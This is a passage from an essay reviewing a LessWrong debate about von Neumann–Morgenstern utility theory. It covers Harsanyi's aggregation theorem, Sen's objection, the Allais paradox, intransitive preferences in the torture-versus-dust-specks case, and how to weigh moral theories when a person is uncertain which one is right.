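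Nyan_sandwich answered that nobody can derive mathematical results "by playing word games", and that an average of different people's utilities doesn't make sense. PhilGoetz had also appealed to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which all of a person's possible futures exist. Nyan_sandwich objected that a deterministic coin toss lands the same way in every world, though someone watching may still assign each side a probability of one half.

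Then nyan_sandwich translated the axioms into claims about people and rejected or questioned each of them:

- Completeness fails because it isn't clear whose preference is meant. Ann prefers X and Bob prefers Y, and neither outcome is better for both.
- Transitivity might hold once someone has repaired completeness, but PhilGoetz hadn't shown it.
- Continuity would need shares of the population to stand in for probabilities, which assumes the averaging that PhilGoetz was trying to prove.
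- Independence fails because adding the same group of people to two outcomes can change which is better.

Nyan_sandwich added that populations can grow and shrink, while probabilities always add up to 1.

The point about completeness shows only that unanimity can't settle every choice. Someone making a moral judgement can still rank X above Y. Conchis was willing to apply the first three axioms to a population but thought independence was the doubtful one, as the user Wei Dai had argued under PhilGoetz's post.

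Wei Dai's counterexample was a person who prefers whichever outcome has the smaller gap between the best-off and the worst-off. Suppose two people have utilities of 5 and 5 in outcome A, and 1 and 3 in outcome B. The gap is 0 in A and 2 in B, so this person prefers A. Now add a third person with a utility of 1 to both outcomes. The gap rises to 4 in A but stays at 2 in B, so the preference reverses. Few people care only about the gap, but anyone who gives equality enough weight will sometimes reverse their preference in this way. Applying independence to groups therefore rules out much of the concern for equality that average utilitarianism omits.

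Conchis agreed that VNM utilities are not comparable between people, but pointed out that welfare utility may be. Conchis also pointed out that average utilitarianism wouldn't follow even if all four axioms applied to populations, because the axioms are compatible with prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

### Apples, oranges and a firewall

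Nyan_sandwich replied that welfare utility was an entirely different concept, which the essay ignored as unrelated to its subject. Nyan_sandwich thought it unfortunate that people used one word for both concepts and confused the two as a result.

Conchis turned the comparison around. If "fruit" means utility, nyan_sandwich was using "fruit" to mean only apples and then saying that fruit can't be orange. Conchis objected that people had been calling oranges fruit for longer, and that readers now had to guess which kind each claim was about. Conchis suggested just saying "apple" or "orange", since the terms "decision utility" and "experienced utility" already existed.

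Nyan_sandwich objected that fruit is a natural category because apples and oranges have a lot in common, while the two kinds of utility don't. In nyan_sandwich's view, VNM utility belongs to decision theory, the aggregation of preferences belongs to moral philosophy, and the two "should be completely firewalled". Conchis answered that this was a poor reason to use the word "utility" for only one of them. Conchis also regarded moral philosophy as a special case of decision theory, and said that decision theory's methods had been useful in ethics. Conchis seems right about the wording, and nyan_sandwich promised to look for a less ambiguous term.

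Another commenter argued that decision theory and ethics have something important in common. In decision theory, independence means that the value of one possible outcome doesn't depend on what would happen otherwise. In ethics, a similar principle would make the value of one person's life independent of who else exists. In both cases, the values can then be added up. The commenter suggested that both fields could ask where to draw the boundary between things we value independently.

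People can therefore disagree about where independence applies. Someone can accept it between possible outcomes, because only one of them will happen, but reject it between people, because they all exist together and can be unequal.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's own argument, from 1955, doesn't put people in the place of possible outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets it out for a fixed population with three premises:

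1. What is better or worse for each person, including lotteries, obeys the VNM axioms.
2. What is better or worse overall obeys them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle ("ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery turns out).

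It follows that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of individual VNM utilities:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where every weight is positive. Most of nyan_sandwich's replies to PhilGoetz don't apply here, because the axioms still concern lotteries.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Give each of them a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut, and let the moral scale run from 0 (both get coconuts) to 1 (both get bananas). Ann's utility for an apple is a and Bob's for a strawberry is s. How good is it overall if Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry? Call the answer x, and compare two coin tosses:

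- On heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts.
- On heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, and on tails Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

With either toss, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. The toss that can leave both with coconuts has an expected moral utility of x/2.

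For the other toss, let w be the moral utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. An apple is as good for Ann as a chance a of a banana and otherwise a coconut. Bob gets a coconut in any case, so the Pareto principle gives "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" a moral utility of aw. If v is the moral utility of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob, then "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob" is worth sv in the same way. Therefore

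x/2 = (aw + sv)/2

x = aw + sv

An egalitarian could reject the comparison between the two tosses, because one toss always treats Ann and Bob alike or nearly so, while the other toss always leaves one person with a coconut and the other person with something better. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the ex ante Pareto principle.

The premise that overall goodness obeys the axioms is also open to doubt. PhilGoetz imagined two nursing home residents, Betty and Veronica, who both like balloons and never remember who got the last one. Veronica likes them slightly more, so maximizing the total means giving her the balloon every day. One commenter replied that if the gift were food and only Veronica were hungry, hardly anyone would object. But if giving the balloon to Betty would be as good as giving it to Veronica, a coin toss between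 them has the same expected moral utility as handing it to Veronica, even though many people would think the toss fairer. The economist Peter Diamond made this kind of objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

For anyone who accepts the premises, VNM theory's usual constraints on preferences under uncertainty, together with the Pareto principle, force their moral ranking to be a sum of other people's VNM utilities. This undermines the separation nyan_sandwich drew between VNM theory and utilitarianism. Nyan_sandwich wrote that the theory has no bearing on utilitarianism beyond those constraints, and didn't expect VNM utility to appear there.

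However, the theorem doesn't supply the missing exchange rate, and nothing in Ann's or Bob's preferences determines w and v. With equal weights on their original scales, the concert beats the film by 1 to 0.6. If Bob's weight is ten times Ann's, the film wins by 6 to 1. Both rankings satisfy all three premises. Multiplying Bob's utilities by 10 no longer has to change the ranking, but only because one can divide his weight by 10 to compensate.

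Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how impartiality would determine the weights. If two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, an impartial judge should count them as equally good, and this puts everyone's utility on the same scale. But the judge must already be able to tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off, which is the kind of interpersonal comparison Sen thought necessary.

### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

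Sen denied that Harsanyi had proved utilitarianism, even if the weights are settled and equal, because the theorem adds up VNM utilities and utilitarians want to add up welfare. Suppose everyone's VNM utility is the square root of their welfare. If two people have welfare levels of 9 and 1, their total welfare is 10, the same as if both had 5, so a utilitarian is indifferent between the two outcomes. But the VNM utilities add up to √9 + √1 = 4 in the unequal outcome and to 2√5, or about 4.47, in the equal one. Harsanyi's sum therefore favours equality here, as a prioritarian would.

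A square root function describes someone who is cautious about their own welfare and would accept a certain 4 in place of an even chance of 9 or 1, though the average of 9 and 1 is 5. The same function makes two people at 4 as good as one at 9 and one at 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this link between the right attitude to inequality and the right attitude to risk is important in itself. To get utilitarianism, Harsanyi would also need people's good to be risk-neutral in welfare, so that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it is as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this looks implausible at first.

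Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a formal reply to Sen. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries without breaking Harsanyi's premises. Under some technical conditions, each person's welfare must then be a VNM utility, and anyone else who accepts the premises must maximize a weighted sum of welfare. But Sen could deny that the ranking can be extended this way. In the square-root case it can't, because the utilitarian is indifferent between two people having welfare of 9 and 1 and both having 5, while Harsanyi's sum is different for the two outcomes.

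Greaves defends Harsanyi in a different way, by questioning whether the numbers 9, 1 and 5 have a definite meaning. Warehouse workers might be able to tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but calling one "twice as big" as the other could mean twice the side, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Greaves thinks "welfare" was similarly indefinite before decision theory. People could say which life was better, but their use of the word didn't settle how to measure the differences, so Harsanyi was free to settle it by using VNM utility. On that scale the unequal outcome has less total welfare than the equal one, and Harsanyi's sum is utilitarian.

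This works only if no other scale better fits what "welfare" already meant. Sen relied on introspection to judge how large differences in welfare are, but Greaves considers introspection too permissive as a test of meaning. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several rival scales, including counting the smallest noticeable steps in pleasure and asking how many years in one state are as good as a year in another. Each depends on its own assumptions. Counting steps, for example, requires assuming that welfare is pleasure and that every noticeable step is worth the same to everyone.

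If Greaves is right, Sen and Harsanyi were disagreeing mainly about which view should be called "utilitarianism". Her defence covers only the measurement of one person's welfare. She accepts the separate objection that the theorem does not determine the weights, so on her account someone still has to decide how much weight to give Bob's film relative to Ann's concert.

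## Do the VNM axioms describe what people want?

Nyan_sandwich didn't think people's preferences obey the VNM axioms, though everything so far has assumed agents whose preferences do. *Pinpointing Utility* recommends the axioms as a standard to adopt. One commenter predicted that anyone who tried to compare a hundred options would find preferences that break them. Nyan_sandwich agreed, and added that the exercise would be pointless if people already complied.

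A person who breaks an axiom is therefore not a counterexample. A better counterexample would be someone who breaks an axiom, thinks it over and doesn't want to change. Nyan_sandwich allowed for this, saying that anyone who values "running in circles" more than the benefits of VNM theory can reject the theory, but only "from outside", because the theory can't be used to decide whether to adopt it.

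In a follow-up on 2 April 2013, nyan_sandwich argued that humans don't have a utility function. Their choices aren't consistent enough for one to exist, and they don't have an explicit one that they try to maximize, even imperfectly. Their deepest values also change. Freedom from authority had once felt to nyan_sandwich like a value beyond argument, but two years later, arguments had changed nyan_sandwich's mind.

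A commenter replied that everyone has a utility function, because the term just means whatever determines how a person acts. Nyan_sandwich rejected this usage in the discussion of *Utility Quilting* (2013), another follow-up, arguing that if you twist things enough, even a rock is a VNM agent that prefers to accelerate in the direction of gravity. Used this way to describe behavior, the theory fits anything, so it makes no predictions.

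### From torture to dust specks

One reader responded to the claim that "most of us" find the axioms reasonable by saying that not everyone does, and that transitivity in particular didn't match their own preferences. Nyan_sandwich trusted transitivity and asked for an example of a cycle of preferences worth keeping. Another commenter gave one based on Yudkowsky's thought experiment about whether to torture one person for 50 years or let an enormous number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye.

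The commenter had three preferences:

- N years of torture for X people is better than N years minus one second for 1,000 times as many people.
- Torture for X people is better than very slightly milder torture, for the same length of time, for 1,000 times as many.
- A very slight momentary pain for any number of people is better than 50 years of torture for one.

A₁ is 50 years of torture for one person. Each step from there, starting with A₂, shortens the torture by a second and multiplies the number of people by 1,000. Fifty years contain about 1.58 billion seconds, so by the time the torture lasts one second, the number of victims has about 4.7 billion digits. Further steps make the pain milder, down to a speck of dust at Aₙ. The commenter prefers A₁ to A₂, A₂ to A₃ and so on down to Aₙ, but also prefers Aₙ to A₁. No utility function can represent these preferences, because u(A₁) would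 have to be greater than itself.

When asked to choose from the whole set, the commenter said the answer might depend on the details and the framing. They couldn't picture all the options together, so they kept going around the loop as they compared them. If forced to choose, they would probably pick the dust specks, mostly because that option stands out, but they would still think the option just before it was better. They expected that only an abstract argument could change their mind about the specks.

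The usual argument against such preferences is the money pump. If you would pay a penny for each swap to an option you prefer, someone can trade you back to your original option and keep the pennies. One trip round this cycle would cost more than $15 million. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, another LessWrong post, raises the objection that you could limit your violations of the axiom to cases where nobody can exploit you. Nobody can sell swaps between billions of torture scenarios. The commenter still has a problem without a swindler, however, because whichever option they choose, they think another one on the list is better.

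Transitivity doesn't determine which preference to give up. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, accepts the steps and concludes that the specks are worse. Nyan_sandwich argued elsewhere on LessWrong that a VNM agent can choose the specks over the torture. The usual argument for choosing torture needs extra assumptions, including that the badness of specks adds up without limit as the number of people grows.

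Suppose someone rates the badness of torturing n people for t seconds as t × (2 − 1/n), so that torturing any number of people is at most twice as bad as torturing one for the same time. This person agrees with the first three steps. The fourth step goes from a billion people to a trillion, which adds about 1.6 to the badness, but shortening the torture by one second subtracts 2. So this person prefers the slightly shorter torture of a trillion people to the torture of a billion. A higher limit would postpone this reversal but not prevent it. Anyone who consistently chooses the specks must accept a similar reversal at some step, and it is hard to justify why it should come at one step rather than another.

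People also produce cycles in less extreme choices. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered participants five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Some participants chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance of winning when comparing the first and last. Tversky had selected people who showed signs of this pattern in an earlier test, so his experiment doesn't show how common it is. Some apparent cycles are noise, since people answer inconsistently when two options are close.

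### Does risk need its own term?

In one of the essay's examples, a whale day is 400 orgasms better than a normal day. In a comment that got no reply, a reader objected that a gamble can't establish this for risk-averse people. They suggested comparing the whale day with 400 guaranteed days with an orgasm, then adding a term for the disutility of risk, which differs from person to person.

As a criticism of the essay's definition, the objection fails, because VNM utilities already include your attitude to risk and a separate term would count it twice. But the commenter might also mean that no single set of utilities captures how people respond to risk, and there is good evidence for that. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. In its usual form, you choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

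| Gamble | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people choose A, because the million is certain, and D, because 10% and 11% feel much the same. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing A means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), while choosing D means that it is smaller. Within each pair, both gambles have the same outcome 89% of the time, and the pairs differ only in that outcome, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Under the independence axiom, this shared part shouldn't affect the choice. The pattern is most common when the prizes are large and hypothetical, so it doesn't show that people break the axiom in every kind of choice.

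Small bets cause a different problem. *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, also from LessWrong, calls expected utility "completely wrong" as a description of human behaviour and cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose that, however rich you were, you would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose also that your last $100 is worth 1 unit of utility. Because you refuse the bet, the next $110 adds at most 1 unit, and the last $100 of that $110 adds at most 10/11. You would refuse the bet again if you were $110 richer, so the following $110 also adds at most 10/11, the next at most (10/11)², and so on. All possible gains add up to at most 11 units.

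A similar calculation shows that losing $1,000 lowers utility by at least 12.2 units. You should therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining a billion dollars, but hardly anyone would refuse that bet. This counts against the familiar explanation that people refuse small bets because each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. It doesn't refute the axioms themselves, since they don't require utility to depend only on total wealth.

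Some theories do add the kind of term the commenter wanted. A discussion of *Longtermism risk and extinction*, on the effective altruists' forum, mentions that the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory is one of several that allow Allais's pattern. Buchak's rule starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each improvement by a function of its probability, not by the probability itself. For a cautious person the function might be p². If nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 2, the values are:

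A: 1

B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

This person prefers A to B and D to C. The same discussion mentions that expected utility can still account for these choices if the outcomes include regret. Getting nothing after giving up a certain million may be worse than getting nothing after a long shot, and in that case gamble B contains an outcome that D doesn't. Including regret is reasonable if people care about it. But someone who adds a new feeling to the outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent can describe anything as a VNM agent, even a rock.

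### Completeness

Another commenter thought a choice between $1 and a 10% chance of $2 showed that completeness fails, because $2 isn't necessarily worth twice as much as $1. Nyan_sandwich replied that nobody should expect one answer for all situations. In the commenter's own later example, you should take the certain dollar if a wizard sells immortality for $1, but the 10% chance if the price is $2. You have a preference in each case, which is all that completeness requires.

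The commenter accepted that this didn't break VNM theory but offered a better example. They had "absolutely no concept" of how to compare dust specks with torture, or how much to pay to avoid a speck. They also couldn't tell whether the difference between 49 and 50 years of torture was larger than that between 50 and 51. Nyan_sandwich answered that the theory only prevents circular preferences and keeps people sane about risk, and that people still have to do the work of deciding what they prefer.

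That is fair if thinking longer would produce an answer, but otherwise the commenter's preferences are incomplete. Incompleteness is different from indifference. If you were indifferent between two careers, an extra dollar of salary in one would make you prefer it, but for most people torn between careers it wouldn't. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and found it hard to accept even as a standard for rational choice.

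There is a money pump for incomplete preferences too. Suppose you can't compare a career in law with one in music, even if the law job pays an extra dollar. You might trade the law job with the extra dollar for the music job, then trade the music job for the law job without it, and end up a dollar worse off. But you can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one you have already given up. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that money-pump arguments depend on an assumption that is probably false, whereas the VNM theorem doesn't need it. The theorem shows what follows if you accept the axioms, but it gives you no reason to accept them. So the objection to completeness stands, although the example with $1 and $2 doesn't support it.

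### World histories and endless lives

A commenter pointed out that *Pinpointing Utility* never defines an outcome. If an outcome is a whole history of the world, "being turned into a whale for a day" doesn't qualify. Nyan_sandwich replied that the phrase stands for a probability distribution over all the histories in which you spend that day as a whale, which the theory can handle like any other lottery.

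The commenter then noticed that if a wizard turns you into a whale, you probably live in a universe with magic, and what the magic does for the rest of time would matter far more than one day in the sea. Nyan_sandwich admitted to having missed this and proposed assuming that wizards are common enough that the whale day doesn't change your view of reality, but rare enough that it is still awesome. This fixes the example, but in ordinary life the value of a sandwich still depends on everything else that the sandwich is evidence for, and nyan_sandwich conceded that calculating it is hopeless. The objection therefore shows how hard the theory is to use, but it doesn't show that the axioms are wrong.

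The commenter who raised the $1 example also doubted that an endless life could have a utility. If a longer life is always better than a shorter one of the same quality, immortality seemed to need an infinite utility, or else good and bad immortality would be equal. The commenter soon realized that utility can keep rising with each day without exceeding a finite limit. If one day has a utility of 1, two days 1.5, three days 1.75 and so on, immortality has a utility of 2. Someone else independently suggested a similar solution, which gives each day a quality score and applies exponential discounting, so that each day's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous day's.

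So the objection fails, but the numbers imply that if immediate death has a utility of 0, a single day of life is as good as a coin toss between immortality and immediate death. They also make an endless life at half quality worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as one perfect day. If each day instead counts for 99.99% of the one before, the endless half-quality life is as good as about 19 perfect years. Someone who finds that too low can discount more slowly, but with any fixed discount, some finite perfect life will match the endless half-quality one.

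Giving immortality infinite utility would break the continuity axiom, because any chance of it, however small, would beat any finite life. *VNM expected utility theory* calls continuity the theory's biggest shortcoming as a standard. It requires that if you prefer green socks to red ones, there is some chance of immortality so small that you would give it up for the green pair. According to the post, this isn't very limiting, since the chance can be as small as you like.

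### Not knowing what you prefer

Even someone who wants to obey the axioms may not know which utility function to use. A commenter asked whether you can average over possible utility functions the way you average over possible outcomes. Nyan_sandwich said no, because utilities from different functions can't be compared, and advised people to "pick one and hope for the best" until someone invented a better method.

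One commenter suggested discarding every option that none of the candidate utility functions would choose. For example, if you like either carrots or apples but don't know which, you won't buy asparagus. They also recommended buying one carrot and one apple to find out which you like before stocking up. But the rule could discard this compromise, even though it can be the best choice under uncertainty, because someone who already knew which they liked would buy only that one.

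The commenter's other proposal was to make the preferences part of the outcome. Suppose a lottery gives A with a chance of 1/3 and B with a chance of 2/3, and you are equally unsure whether your preferences are U1 or U2. There are now four outcomes:

- A, if your preferences are U1: 1/6
- B, if your preferences are U1: 1/3
- A, if your preferences are U2: 1/6
- B, if your preferences are U2: 1/3

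Nyan_sandwich first objected that the wording treated utility as enjoyment, but had just worked through the mathematics with a friend and thought this approach was fully general. It still didn't determine how much U1 should count relative to U2. That weight would have to come from moral philosophy, as the candidate functions had.

*Utility Quilting* illustrates this with a choice of lunch. You can order soup or a bagel, and there is a 30% chance that your teeth will turn out to be sore. Soup has a utility of 1 and the bagel 0 if your teeth are sore, and the reverse if they aren't. You can't average these utilities until you weight the two scales, because they have separate units, as Ann's and Bob's did. If the scale for teeth that aren't sore gets 1/5 the weight of the other, soup has an expected utility of 0.3 and the bagel 0.7 × 1/5 = 0.14, so soup is the better choice. With equal weights,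 the bagel would be better, at 0.7 to soup's 0.3.

The weight of 1/5 means that the extra pleasure of the bagel is a fifth as important as the pain that soup would spare you, so you should order soup unless you are more than 83% sure that your teeth are fine. The weight therefore describes one person's choices between lotteries, so the method doesn't break nyan_sandwich's ban on comparing different agents. The zero points of the two scales don't matter as long as what you order can't affect your teeth. If you could take a painkiller first, you would also need to know how much better a day without toothache is, which neither scale measures.

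The post then treats moral theories the same way it treated sore teeth, so changing your mind about ethics becomes an ordinary change in probabilities. In the comments, nyan_sandwich compared this to a father who starts losing at chess on purpose because his daughter has homework to do. His moves look inconsistent to anyone who watches only the board. A reader asked how an observer could tell such an agent from an irrational one. nyan_sandwich conceded that this was probably impossible, but said that large changes of mind should become rarer as the agent learned more.

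By July 2013 nyan_sandwich had also posted a draft that used VNM theory to handle preference uncertainty, with eating meat as its main example. Suppose a hamburger is 1 unit better than a salad if eating meat is fine, and k units worse if it is wrong. If p is the probability that it is wrong, you should choose the salad when

p × k > 1 − p

Someone who would give up the hamburger once p reached 1% has a k of 99. One such judgment fixes the weight between two theories, and n theories require n − 1 judgments.

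The draft rejects normalization rules that would set the weights automatically. One such rule gives every candidate utility function the same variance, a measure of how widely its values are spread. If the hamburger and the salad are the only options and count equally, this sets k to 1, so you would eat meat unless you thought doing so was more likely wrong than not. Nyan_sandwich argued that people who disagree with that conclusion should reject the rule and keep their preferences. A critic replied that this doesn't help people who have several moral theories and don't know how to weigh them, which is the situation the method was meant for.

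A worse problem came from *Utility Quilting*'s claim that if you are unsure of a weight, you can use its expected value. A commenter on the draft imagined that one theory's weight is equally likely to be twice or half the other's. If you set either weight to 1, the other averages (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, so whichever theory you use as the unit counts for less.

The choice of unit can greatly change the result. Suppose you think a human life is equally likely to matter as much as a chicken's or a million times as much. On average, a human is then worth about two chickens if you measure in human lives, but about 500,000 if you measure in chicken lives.

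Nyan_sandwich called the problem "pretty serious". Someone suggested a geometric mean, which gives √(2 × 0.5) = 1 whichever weight you fix. Nyan_sandwich objected to adopting a formula just because its flaws weren't obvious yet. Another commenter proposed starting with preferences between pairs of a moral theory and an outcome, instead of a separate utility function for each theory. Nyan_sandwich agreed that starting with utility functions had been the wrong approach, and added a note to the draft saying large parts of it were obsolete.
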